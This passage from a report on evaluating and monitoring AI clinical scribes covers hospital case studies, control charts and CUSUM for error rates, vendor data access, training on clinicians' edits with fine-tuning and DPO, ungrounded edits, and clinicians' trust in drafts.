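| Model update | The errors began when the model changed, while the prompt and template stayed the same | The old model, or a prompt adapted to the new one |
| Missing chart data | The chart had the fact, but the software never received it | Access to more of the chart |

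The AI model is not always at fault. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, by Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, describes a scribe pilot that began at UW Health in Wisconsin in June 2024. Professional coders checked whether the notes supported the diagnosis codes clinicians had entered. The share of supported codes fell from 79% before the scribe to 35% with it.

The coders reviewed 797 visits and found that the main problem was the template. The old template had copied the visit's diagnoses into the note, which reminded clinicians to document the evidence for them, but the template used with the scribe left them out. In July, UW Health introduced a new template that included the diagnoses again, and accuracy returned to its earlier level. Clinicians also received training, so the template may not explain all of the improvement. A hospital that had seen only the drop in accuracy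 from 79% to 35% could easily have blamed the language model.

Sometimes the cause of a problem lies outside the software. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced MedLog, describes a model that Clalit Health Services in Israel used to predict hospital admissions. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in the results of one blood test, and staff traced it to a new testing kit that laboratories had been using since March. The effect on the predictions was small, but nobody would have found the cause by examining the model. For an AI scribe, the equivalent might be new microphones or a different interpreting service.

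### Changing one thing and testing it

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole cycle at Canvas Medical, which makes both a record system and a scribe, Hyperscribe. Between September and December 2025, clinicians submitted 107 comments on the scribe. Eight were about the scribe confusing speakers. In one case, it had recorded the psychiatric problems of a patient's father as the patient's own.

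Hyperscribe logs each step from the audio to the chart entry, so the developers could trace complaints about speaker confusion to a prompt with vague instructions about speakers. They rewrote the prompt to distinguish the patient, the clinician and family members, and switched to a speech recognition service that was better at telling speakers apart. Complaints then dropped to two. Because the developers made both changes, nobody can tell which one helped, and that matters if the new service costs more than the old one.

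Some comments led to no software changes because the clinician had misunderstood a feature or wanted a personal layout. The developers' list of open problems also included data from one patient appearing in another's record, with no clear cause.

Canvas tests each new version on 823 stored cases, 736 from real visits and 87 synthetic. Clinicians wrote scoring criteria for each case, which took 919 hours in total. Because a language model can write a different note each time, every version drafts ten notes per case. Running and scoring one version costs about $3,600.

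The median score was between 83% and 84% for the first four versions, even though the developers had revised the prompts and restructured the software. It rose to about 95% when they switched to newer language models, and stayed there for the last two versions. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models probably contributed more than the changes to the prompts and structure.

The prompt changes may still have helped. If speaker confusion affects 2% of cases, removing it completely will barely move the median. The developers should also count how many of the cases that had the error the new version gets right, and how many of the other cases it gets wrong for the first time.

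Both counts matter because errors are usually more common in stored cases than in notes from ordinary visits. Suppose a hospital has 300 stored cases, 40 with speaker confusion and 260 without. A new prompt fixes 30 of the 40 but introduces an error into 15 of the 260, a net gain of 15 notes among the stored cases. In a normal week, only 10 of the hospital's 500 notes have speaker confusion. At the same rates, the new prompt would fix about 7 or 8 of those and introduce errors into about 28 of the other 490.

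Each stored Canvas case starts with a transcript, so developers can use it to test a new prompt but not a new speech recognition service, for which they would need the audio. They also need feedback from real use, since the stored cases didn't reveal that clinicians couldn't stop a paused recording.

In Canvas's live feedback, the share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December, while the share of positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. This is encouraging, but the comments came from a small group of early users and don't measure how often the scribe made errors. The clinicians who disliked the scribe most may have stopped using it.

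### Telling a real change from chance

After a release, the share of notes with a correction will vary from week to week even if the scribe is no better or worse. A control chart shows how much of this variation could be due to chance. Suppose clinicians sign 500 AI-drafted notes a week and have been correcting errors in 6% of them. If p is the usual share and n is the number of notes, the chart's limits are

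p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = 0.06 ± 3 × √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 500) = 0.06 ± 0.032,

or about 2.8% and 9.2%. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of chance variation. If nothing has changed, about 99.7% of weeks should fall within three standard deviations of the average. So 40 corrected notes in a week (8%) is no reason to think that the scribe has become worse, but 50 (10%) is worth investigating.

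The chart detects large changes quickly and small ones slowly. If the true rate doubled to 12%, the first week would almost certainly be above the upper limit. If it rose to 8%, each week would have only about an 18% chance of crossing the limit, so the hospital would typically wait more than a month for a signal. A common extra rule is to investigate when eight weeks in a row are above the average. If each week is equally likely to be above or below it, the chance that any given eight weeks are all above it is 1 in 256.

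A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better at finding small, lasting changes. It adds up the weekly excess over the average, after subtracting a small allowance for chance, and resets to zero if the total would become negative. In this example, the average is 30 corrected notes a week and the standard deviation is about 5.3. With an allowance of half a standard deviation, each week adds its number of corrected notes minus about 32.7. Four weeks with 39, 38, 40 and 41 corrected notes give running totals of 6.3, 11.6, 18.9 and 27.2. If the warning level is four standard deviations (21.2), the fourth week triggers a warning, although every week stayed below the chart's upper limit of 46 notes.

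These calculations assume that the notes are independent, but one doctor's notes tend to have similar errors, and she may see many patients one week and none the next. The hospital should check the limits against several months of past data and widen them if ordinary weeks often fall outside them. After a fix has clearly lowered the rate, it should calculate new limits from the weeks since the release. Otherwise, the rate could climb back to 6% without anyone noticing.

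A point below the lower limit should prompt an audit of signed notes, in case clinicians are checking less.

At UW Health, Afshar and colleagues used a control chart to help decide who should have a licence for the scribe. It tracked how often clinicians used the scribe, with a lower limit of 48%. They also compared visits with and without the scribe over two-week periods, to see whether a software change had affected the time spent on notes. The same kind of comparison works for correction rates if only some clinicians get a new version. If their rate falls from 6% to 3% while everyone else's falls from 6% to 5%, the new version probably accounts for two of the three percentage points.

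### Splitting the chart

A chart that covers the whole hospital can hide a bad update. Suppose 100 of the 500 weekly notes come from a new model version, and clinicians correct 15 of them. They correct 24 of the other 400, which is the usual 6%. The overall rate is 39 out of 500, or 7.8%, well within the limits. A separate chart for the new version would reveal the problem, because its 15% rate is above the upper limit of 13.1% for 100 notes.

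Splitting by clinician prevents the opposite mistake. Suppose one doctor writes 50 notes a week and corrects 15 of them, while her colleagues write 450 and also correct 15. If she goes on leave and they see her patients, the overall correction rate drops from 6% to about 3.3%, and within a few weeks the chart will probably signal an improvement, although the scribe hasn't changed. In the UCSF feedback, one physician wrote 151 of the 467 comments, so that physician's holiday could have changed those figures a lot.

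Unusual results in small groups can disappear in the average. One of the MedLog pilots recorded 2.9 million predictions of missed appointments at Mount Sinai in New York. The model predicted that 31.7% of patients with evening appointments would miss them, but 58.5% did. These appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so they had almost no effect on the overall results.

But a smaller group's rate varies more by chance. For a doctor with 25 notes a week, the upper limit is about 20%, so her chart can't distinguish one corrected note from five. Combining four weeks of notes lowers the limit to 13.1% but delays the warning. In the MedLog pilot in Bern, Switzerland, a CUSUM comparing how well a model worked for men and women briefly crossed its warning level in February 2026. Noori and colleagues think the likely cause was the small number of patients in some periods, since the gap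 soon narrowed again.

### Alarms in Bern and messages in New York

The Bern pilot is the clearest example of MedLog records leading to a change. The intensive care unit at the University Hospital was testing BEACON, an AI model that recalculates each patient's risk of circulatory and respiratory failure every five minutes. Clinicians complained that it often raised alarms just after patients arrived. Across the 212 logged admissions, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour.

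In the first hour, patients who later deteriorated had about as many alarms as patients who remained stable, so these alarms did little to distinguish the two groups. Doctors were also already at the bedside. The hospital began withholding alarms during that hour, which removed about one in six of all alarms.

The log also revealed a fault that clinicians could not have seen. BEACON's risk estimates fell as a patient's last laboratory result got older, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. The average estimate dropped from 0.18 when the result was less than two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned that doctors order fewer tests for patients they aren't worried about. A falling score could reassure a doctor when it only meant that nobody had done a test recently.

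The pilots in Vietnam and San Diego also found weaknesses that developers could work on. In Ho Chi Minh City, a model that monitored 15 tetanus patients kept raising alerts while they recovered, probably because its training data contained few recovering patients. In San Diego, researchers asked a language model the same questions about sepsis cases several times. Its answers matched 95.4% of the time overall, but only 86.4% when it had to identify an infection. Questions with inconsistent answers are a good place to look for errors, although consistent answers can also be wrong.

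Records of how staff in New York handled AI-drafted replies helped to evaluate changes to the prompts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. They could start from an AI draft, write their own reply or ignore the draft. After the health system refined the prompts, use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20%, and the effect was largest among physicians.

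The study compared use before and after the changes, so part of the increase may have come from staff getting used to the drafts. Overall use was 19.4%, close to the later figure, which suggests that only a small part of the data came from the earlier period, when use was 12%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that use was also low in other real-world pilots of this kind of tool, where clinicians also had to edit nearly every draft.

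The New York records show that the software drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of the messages never received a reply. Drafting fewer replies might therefore help staff more than changing the prompt again. The records also show that physicians preferred shorter drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones, so a single prompt may not suit both. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, staff took a median of 331 seconds to respond with a draft and 355 seconds without one, but reviewing and editing drafts often cancelled out the time saved.

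Neither case shows that patients did better. In Bern, doctors received fewer alarms, but some of the withheld ones may have been useful. The pilot was part of a larger trial designed to measure deaths within 28 days and the severity of organ failure, and the alarm counts don't show either. Clinicians also ordered lactate tests more often after BEACON's alarms (in 74% of four-hour periods, compared with 60% at other times), but the patient's deterioration could have caused both the alarm and the test. In New York, staff used more drafts, but the figures don't show whether the replies they sent were correct. If the new prompts made drafts more convincing but no more accurate, staff would use more of them and more errors could reach patients.

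### What San Francisco measures

UCSF developed a set of measures for its scribes before applying them across the health system. Staff collected possible measures from published studies, then asked a panel of clinicians, data scientists, researchers and AI officers to rate each one from 1 to 9. A measure went forward if it scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. An abstract published by the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2025) reports that the process produced 14 measure concepts covering fairness, robustness, workflow, value and clinicians' experience. UCSF provides the full specifications on request.

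The feasibility score helps a hospital start quickly, but it can exclude expensive measures. A measure with a 9 for importance and a 4 for feasibility would not go forward. Checking signed notes against audio could fail this test, although it is the only direct way to find out what clinicians miss.

Jinoos Yazdany, who leads AI monitoring at UCSF, presented some of this work at a National Academies workshop in April 2026. Her slides, published with Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*, list automation bias and deskilling (the loss of skills that people no longer practise) among the things UCSF monitors, alongside use, workflow, and the experience of patients and staff. UCSF tracks changes in editing over time separately for the history of the present illness and for the assessment and plan. Separate tracking is sensible because a doctor may stop checking the history while still rewriting every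 plan. Her team is also building language models that find serious safety problems in clinicians' comments. In an example from her own practice, Yazdany and a patient decided to stop the drug tacrolimus because of serious side effects, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus".

Average note length at UCSF rose from 5,683 to 5,961 characters, or about 5%. Note length is easy to measure, and the increase may be worth investigating, but a longer note can be more complete or more repetitive.

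Someone also has to act on the results. John Lee, an emergency physician who spoke at the same workshop, described monitoring after deployment as "Dashboards no one has staff to act on". In a 20-clinician pilot at UW Health, coders spent 598 hours checking diagnoses over about 15 weeks, which is roughly one full-time job. For the next phase, the hospital built a language model to select notes for the coders to review.

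### When only the vendor has the drafts

Vendors also monitor their scribes. In a KFF Health News article that HealthDay carried in May 2026, Abridge says that it tests new models against previous versions and, after a release, monitors star ratings, written feedback and clinicians' edits. It can see patterns across many hospitals, including rare errors that a single hospital might encounter once a year. But the vendor can't tell from an edit count how serious a wrong dose was for a particular patient, and it has an obvious interest in favourable results.

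The two sides therefore have different jobs.

| Step | Hospital | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Group and rank errors | Judge the possible harm to patients | Look for the same errors at other hospitals |
| Find the cause | Check templates, microphones and chart data | Check speech recognition, prompts and models |
| Test the fix | Provide difficult local cases and the correct answers | Run them through the old and new versions |
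| Release | Choose the first users and warn them | Announce the change and keep the old version available |
| Watch the rate | Count corrections and audit signed notes | Monitor edits and ratings across customers |

If only the vendor has the drafts, the hospital can't do most of its share. It can still collect complaints and compare the signed notes with the audio, if it has the audio. But it can't count corrections, so it has no control chart and can't calculate a catch rate. If the vendor announces that an update halved the number of wrong doses, the hospital can't check. It also can't build a set of stored drafts to compare a new version with the current one, or this vendor's system with a competitor's.

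The problem is more urgent when an update goes wrong. Suppose a new prompt makes the AI write "continue" instead of "stop" for some medications, and the vendor fixes it after nine days. The hospital needs to find every note that the faulty prompt produced, including those that doctors signed unchanged. Without the drafts and their version numbers, it would have to review every AI-assisted note from those nine days or rely on the vendor's list.

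Asking the vendor for the data afterwards may not work. In the Davis pilot, the vendor could supply editing figures for only about an eighth of the notes. US regulators are also unlikely to be much help at present. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at MedStar Health, says in the HealthDay article that no federal safeguard exists to vet scribe software. The government has also proposed dropping a requirement for model cards.

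The contract is therefore the best place to solve this. It should require the vendor to deliver every draft to the hospital, along with the versions of the model, prompt and template that produced it, and to announce changes in advance. It should also let the hospital test a new version on its own cases and go back to the old one if the error rate rises.

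## Training models on clinicians' edits

A vendor can also use drafts and signed versions to train the model. If patients' permission covers this reuse, every edited note provides corrections from someone who was at the visit. But doctors edit to finish a note, and training on an edit that improves the note can make the next model worse.

### Two ways to learn from a pair of texts

A language model writes a note roughly one word at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability, based on the source and on what it has written so far. Training changes these probabilities.

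The simpler method is to fine-tune the model on the signed note. For each word of the note, the software calculates a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave that word. In the chest-pain visit, the model might have given "denies" a probability of 0.7 and "reports" 0.2. The doctor signed "reports", so the loss is −log 0.2 = 1.6. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.2. The software adds up the losses for all the words and adjusts the model to reduce the total. This method never uses the draft, so "denies" becomes less likely only because "reports" becomes more likely.

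Preference training uses both texts and teaches the model to favour one over the other. Earlier methods trained a second model to score texts, then used trial and error to make the first model write texts with high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the second model. For a source x, a signed version s and a draft d, the loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) is

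loss = −log σ( β × log[π(s|x) ÷ π₀(s|x)] − β × log[π(d|x) ÷ π₀(d|x)] ),

averaged over all the pairs. The terms are:

- π(s|x), the probability that the model in training gives the whole signed version, given the source
- π₀(s|x), the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives the same text
- π(d|x) and π₀(d|x), the same two probabilities for the draft
- β, a number that sets how strongly training holds the model to the frozen copy
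- σ, the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1

The first ratio measures how much more likely the signed version has become since training began, and the second does the same for the draft. At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. Since σ(0) is 0.5, the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the signed version and halves that of the draft, the number in the outer brackets becomes 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.69. Applying σ gives 0.67, and the loss drops to 0.41.

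Training gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's writing could become incoherent.

### Which method suits edits

Preference data usually comes from having a model write two separate answers and asking someone to pick one. A draft and its signed version are much more alike. In the chest-pain note, everything before "denies" is the same in both texts, so it cancels out of the DPO loss. The words after "denies" are also the same, but the text leading up to them differs. DPO therefore makes them more likely in the signed version and less likely in the draft, although the doctor had no objection to them.

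Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, tried to avoid this problem at Abridge, the scribe company. Their method aligns the AI draft with the clinician's edited version and treats each word separately. Training makes the model more likely to produce words the clinician kept or added, and less likely to produce words the clinician deleted. Abridge's software did not log keystrokes, so they had to reconstruct the edits from the finished texts.

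The training data came from 70 notes by seven physicians, and editing had changed only about 6% of the words. In two of the examples, the draft was just "chest pain". The clinician changed one to "Confirms chest pain" and the other to "Denies chest pain". A model can learn from this only if it also gets the conversation, because identical drafts received opposite corrections.

On a small, old model (GPT-2), the word-by-word method scored 0.394 for overlap with the edited notes, compared with 0.381 for fine-tuning and 0.379 for DPO. DPO beat fine-tuning on only two of the four measures of overlap, though Yao and colleagues write that it did better. These differences are too small, and the model too weak, to show which method to use for a modern scribe.

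Plain fine-tuning on the edits also made a larger model worse at its earlier work, lowering its overlap score on the original test conversations from 36.1 to 34.3. Mixing in one old example for every two new ones, and training on both word by word, raised the score to 36.3. A vendor that trains on one hospital's edits should therefore also test the new model on other hospitals' notes.

Research outside medicine shows more clearly when each method works. Gao and colleagues (2024) studied models that infer a user's unstated preferences from edits to emails and news summaries, with software playing the user. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, adapted those tasks to compare training methods. One simulated user fixed everything that didn't match its preferences, and another fixed only some of it each time. After training, the researchers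 measured how much editing the thorough user still had to do, as a fraction of the draft's length. The fraction can exceed 1 if the user adds a lot of text.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
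| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the edited text, so it works best when the editor has fixed everything. DPO only needs the edited text to be better than the draft. A busy doctor who corrects a wrong dose but leaves clumsy paragraphs therefore favors the case for DPO or a mixture of the two methods, but neither option was reliable. When the editor was thorough, DPO made the summaries worse than no training on the edits did, and models trained with it tended to repeat themselves until the software cut them off.

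Misra and colleagues also analyse a third method, which treats the amount of editing as a penalty and trains the model to minimise it. They did not test it, and it would be a bad fit for clinical notes. A doctor who signs without reading makes no edits, so the model would get the best possible score for an unchecked draft.

### How a correct edit can teach a model to invent

In the earlier case, a patient points to a rash without saying where it is, and the doctor types "right arm" into the note. The edit is correct and makes the note more useful.

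Now suppose a vendor fine-tunes its model on 100 visits like this one. The signed notes put the rash on the right arm in 55 visits and on the left in 45, and nothing in the audio separates the two groups. The model can learn to name an arm, but not which arm is correct. If it always picks the more likely word, it will write "right" for every patient. Its notes were incomplete before training, but now 45% of them will contain a false statement that looks just like a careful observation.

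DPO has the same problem, since it would teach the model to prefer a note that names an arm to one that doesn't. The training method can't fix this, because the doctor's edit is ungrounded, meaning that it used information the model never received. A model can learn from a grounded edit, such as changing "denies" to "reports", because it had the information it needed to get that word right.

### How common ungrounded edits are

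Jeong and colleagues looked for ungrounded edits in 30,000 de-identified encounters from a deployed scribe, covering more than 50 specialties between 2023 and 2026. They examined only the assessment and plan, where doctors record their conclusions and next steps. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one ungrounded edit.

The estimate that 45.6% of notes contain ungrounded edits is less precise than the size of the dataset suggests. A language model flagged 57% of the notes. One author then checked 20 encounters by hand and agreed with the flag in 80% of them, so the estimate is 0.57 × 0.80. With a sample of 20, the true share of correct flags could easily be from 58% to 92%, which would put the estimate between 33% and 52%. Even a third of notes would be too many to ignore, and the estimate leaves out any ungrounded edits in notes the model did not flag.

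The study's two lead authors did the work as interns at Abridge, several other authors list the company as an affiliation, and it helps fund another author's laboratory. Abridge has an interest in showing that edits are valuable training data, though the study's main finding is a warning about using them carelessly.

### Sorting and undoing edits

The Irvine researchers sorted edits by topic, such as medication or symptoms, but a change to a medication can be a good lesson or a bad one. Besides separating clinical edits from non-clinical ones, Jeong and colleagues give each atomic edit (the smallest change made for a single reason) up to two further labels:

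- grounded or ungrounded, for clinical edits only
- global or personal, depending on whether most clinicians would make the same change or it reflects one person's taste

Their software, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compares the draft with the edited text, reads everything the drafting model had received, and labels each edit. It then undoes the unwanted ones by removing additions, restoring deletions and putting back the original words. One filter undoes ungrounded edits, and a stricter one also undoes personal edits. In an invented note, they would work like this:

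| Edit | Labels | After the grounded filter | After the stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Denies chest pain" becomes "reports chest pain" | Clinical, grounded, global | Kept | Kept |
| The doctor adds a blood result that arrived after the visit | Clinical, ungrounded, global | Undone | Undone |
| The doctor turns a paragraph into bullet points | Non-clinical, personal | Kept | Undone |

The filter changes only the copy used for training, so the blood result stays in the patient's record but the model isn't trained to write it.

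The filter relies on labels assigned by software, and experts often disagreed with them. The labels matched the experts' judgments 75% of the time on clinical versus non-clinical edits and, for one of the three drafting models, 78% of the time on grounded versus ungrounded edits. On global versus personal edits, they matched in 13 of 25 cases (52%), about the rate expected by chance. The experts also found this distinction difficult, and all three agreed in only 16 of the 25 cases. A vendor should therefore be wary of removing edits because software labels them personal.

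### What happened after training

No public collection of real drafts and clinicians' edits exists, so Jeong and colleagues made a partly artificial one. They took 5,821 admissions with a clinician-written hospital course from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Three small open models (Gemma, Qwen and Llama) each drafted a hospital course from the earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts to match the clinicians' versions, changing the medical content first and the style second.

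Nurse practitioners with hospital experience reviewed 25 of these simulated edits and considered all of them reasonable. The content of 21 edits matched the clinician's summary, and the other four edits did not change the medical content.

Jeong and colleagues then fine-tuned the three models on the edited texts, with and without filtering. They used MEDCON, which runs from 0 to 1, to compare the medical terms in the model's summary with those in the clinician's. They used other scores to compare the summary with the notes that the model had received, including an accuracy rating from 1 to 5 and the share of the summary's statements that the notes support.

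For Qwen, the researchers also tried removing only some of the ungrounded edits. All accuracy scores below are on the 1 to 5 scale, although the study reports some on a 0 to 1 scale.

| Training of Qwen | MEDCON | Accuracy | Statements supported by the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.253 | 3.39 | 90.0% |
| All edits | 0.380 | 1.94 | 75.3% |
| 30% of ungrounded edits removed | 0.382 | 2.21 | 78.3% |
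| 50% removed | 0.372 | 2.40 | 81.1% |
| 75% removed | 0.376 | 2.72 | 82.8% |
| 100% removed | 0.371 | 3.32 | 88.0% |

Training on all the edits made Qwen's summaries look much more like a clinician's, but a quarter of their statements had no support in the notes. When the filter removed every edit it labelled ungrounded, Qwen kept about 93% of the MEDCON gain and almost all of its original accuracy. So the ungrounded edits caused most of the loss in accuracy and very little of the MEDCON gain. Accuracy rises steadily down the table, which suggests that even an imperfect filter is worth using.

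A hospital that looked only at MEDCON would have chosen the model trained with 30% of the ungrounded edits removed, which had the second-lowest accuracy in the table. The researchers had removed unsupported statements from the clinicians' summaries used in the test, so models got no credit if they happened to match one. But MEDCON measures what a summary has in common with the clinician's, and it isn't designed to check the rest of the summary against the patient's notes.

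The other models followed a similar pattern. Training on all the edits lowered Llama's accuracy from 2.92 to 1.95 and Gemma's from 2.32 to 2.14. With the grounded filter, Gemma's rose to 3.16. The trained models also wrote more. Qwen's average summary grew from 109 words to 280 with all the edits and 220 with the grounded filter, which gave it more chances to mention the right things. A larger share of its statements also matched the clinician's, so the extra length doesn't fully explain the gain.

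Nurse practitioners also compared summaries for 10 admissions with those from the untrained models, judging only how well the notes supported them.

| Training | Better supported than before | About equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Grounded filter | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Stricter filter | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Ten admissions are too few to rank the two filters, but the result for unfiltered edits is consistent with the automatic scores. The nurses did not judge whether the summaries were more useful.

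### Why real edits may give different results

GPT-5.5 was an unusual editor because it had a finished summary to copy from and was instructed to add every clinical detail missing from the draft. Its edits lengthened the average Qwen draft from 107 words to 305, although the instructions also asked for a similar length. In the Melbourne emergency department, doctors' edits made the notes only about a fifth longer. A model may therefore learn less from doctors' edits than from GPT-5.5's, but training on them unfiltered may also do less harm.

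The simulation also didn't include editors who get tired, skip paragraphs or sign drafts without reading them. The study therefore can't show what happens when errors from the draft remain in the edited text, as is normal in a clinic.

Using the same language model to make the edits and to sort them may have made the filter look better than it is. When Jeong and colleagues sorted the edits with Claude Opus 4.8 instead, Qwen's accuracy after training was 2.85 rather than 3.32. That is still much better than 1.94, but the drop from 3.39 is no longer trivial. Some edits may also have looked ungrounded only because the database lacked the note that supported them.

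Discharge summaries are based on written notes that software can search, but visit notes are based on speech. If the transcript misses the patient's "mm-hm", a correct edit will look ungrounded and the filter will restore the error. Nobody has yet published a test that uses this filter to train a working scribe on real edits, or checked whether doctors then find fewer errors in its drafts. The study did not try DPO.

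### Errors that nobody corrected

The filter examines only edits, so it misses errors the doctor left alone. In the chest-pain visit, the transcript mentions the father's heart attack and the signed note doesn't. Fine-tuning on that note teaches the model to leave out such a history. The word-by-word method of Yao and colleagues has the same weakness, because it treats every word the clinician kept as verified.

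In DPO, by contrast, an unedited draft has no effect on training. The signed version and the draft are identical, so the two halves of the formula cancel and the loss stays at 0.69 regardless of the model's outputs. DPO therefore doesn't reinforce the errors in unedited drafts, but it can't learn from the good ones either.

In the earlier example of 10,000 notes, the drafts contained 1,000 errors, of which clinicians corrected 600. A model fine-tuned to imitate the signed notes perfectly would make only the other 400, which are the errors that clinicians tend to miss. If clinicians missed them all again, 4% of signed notes would still have an error, as before, but the hospital's chart would show no corrections, as if the drafts were perfect.

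Leaving out notes that doctors signed within a few seconds would remove some of these bad examples, but also many correct drafts. A better source is the random audit of signed notes, because the vendor can train on the reviewers' corrected text instead of the signed version. An audit of 400 notes might yield only 16 such corrections, though, so they may be more useful for testing a new model than for training it.

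### Models trained on AI-written records

As more notes begin as AI drafts, more of the text available for training will be partly written by earlier models. Shih (2026), in *Clinical Model Autophagy*, argues that this could gradually erase rare findings. Language models tend to produce common wording, so a draft may describe an unusual case as an ordinary one. If the next model is trained on that record, it has fewer unusual cases to learn from and becomes even less likely to describe one. Computer scientists call this decline model collapse.

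Shih gives the example of a cancer scan with a bright spot. A future model copies the measurement correctly but calls the spot normal activity instead of a growing tumour. The report otherwise reads well, so a hurried doctor may miss the error. Shih says this is a thought experiment, and the article contains no data.

How often doctors put the rare finding back largely determines whether the decline would continue. Suppose each new model mentions a finding 10% less often than the records it learned from. If doctors never restore it, the records will mention it in only about 35% of true cases after ten rounds of training, and eventually in almost none. If doctors restore half of the missing mentions each round, the share settles at about 91%, and if they restore a tenth, at about 53%. So careful checking can stop the decline, but automation bias could still leave many rare findings out of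 the records.

The risk is also likely to be greater when a model is trained only on old notes, because those notes don't record what clinicians left out. A scribe trained on both audio and notes still receives new patients' descriptions of unusual symptoms in the audio, and a reviewer can check that audio for omissions.

Shih proposes marking AI-assisted entries so that developers can exclude them, and keeping protected collections of records that clinicians wrote without AI. These collections would be useful for comparison but wouldn't make training safe. Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on the original clinician-written summaries, and all three models became less faithful to their sources on every measure. Those summaries, too, contained information that the models had no access to.

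Excluding every AI-assisted note would also throw away the corrections, which are the most useful part. An audit trail shows which words came from the draft and which the doctor typed, so a developer could leave out the passages the doctor left unchanged and still train on the grounded corrections.

Tests for lost findings need deliberately chosen cases. If a finding occurs in one visit in 1,000, a random set of 300 stored visits has a 74% chance of containing none. On a set without the finding, a model that never mentions it would get the same score as one that always mentions it when present. A hospital could instead collect a few dozen visits with rare diagnoses or unusual symptoms, have clinicians confirm the findings from the source, and run every new model on the same set.

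## Helping clinicians trust drafts to the right degree

Some drafts will be wrong however well a vendor trains its model, so clinicians have to decide how closely to read each one. Human-factors researchers call trust in a system calibrated when it matches what the system can do. *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, distinguishes calibration from two related qualities. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity is whether a person trusts some parts of a system more than others. A doctor whose trust is specific might read an AI scribe's medication lines closely and its social history quickly.

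*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) adds that trust should match how the system performs under the conditions its users experience. The system's average performance across all of a vendor's customers may therefore be a poor guide for a clinic where half the visits involve an interpreter.

### Two rates

Questionnaires about trust can't show whether it is calibrated, because they don't measure what clinicians do with right and wrong drafts. Two rates can:

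wrong lines accepted = wrong lines signed without correction ÷ all wrong lines

sound lines rejected = sound lines discarded or needlessly rewritten ÷ all sound lines

For errors in the text of the draft, the share that clinicians miss is 100% minus the catch rate. Counting lines works better than counting whole drafts here, because a draft with one wrong dose may also have 30 correct lines.

Suppose four doctors each receive 1,000 drafted lines, 50 of them wrong.

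| Doctor | Wrong lines accepted | Sound lines rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Signs everything unchanged | 50 of 50 (100%) | 0 of 950 (0%) |
| Rewrites everything correctly | 0 of 50 (0%) | 950 of 950 (100%) |
| Rewrites half the lines at random | 25 of 50 (50%) | 475 of 950 (50%) |
| Checks where errors are likely | 5 of 50 (10%) | 19 of 950 (2%) |

Only the fourth doctor has calibrated trust. The third is neither trusting nor suspicious on average, but her edits are unrelated to where the errors are.

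Calculating the first rate, like the catch rate, requires the source, the draft and the signed version. The second also requires a record of the drafts that clinicians discarded and, if possible, their reasons for editing. It is less exact because reviewers have to decide which edits were needless, and because the billing and insurance edits that Guo and colleagues heard about don't mean that a clinician distrusts the draft.

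Too little trust is also a problem. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians' comments suggested that even minor perceived inaccuracies led some of them to ignore the AI summaries entirely.

Neither rate includes the time clinicians spend reading sound drafts. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases. They rated the drafts close to their own usual standard and changed only 8.3% on average, but reported no significant time savings because they were still responsible for every statement and had to check them all.

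### What clinicians can't learn from their own drafts

Using an AI scribe doesn't necessarily make a clinician better at judging it. Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (*Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, 2025) surveyed 46 clinicians before a pilot in Pennsylvania and 37 of them after five weeks of use. Average confidence that AI could record and interpret a conversation appropriately went from 4.78 to 4.86 on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Six clinicians came to agree that AI could do this, and five came to disagree.

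Clinicians also get biased evidence, because they see only the errors they catch. If 5% of medication lines are wrong and a doctor catches 60% of the errors, she sees errors in 3% of the lines.

Even complete feedback on each case may not be enough for clinicians to trust an AI to the right degree. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented drug. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were unrelated to recovery, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the outcome after every decision.

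The physicians still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 50. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not notice.

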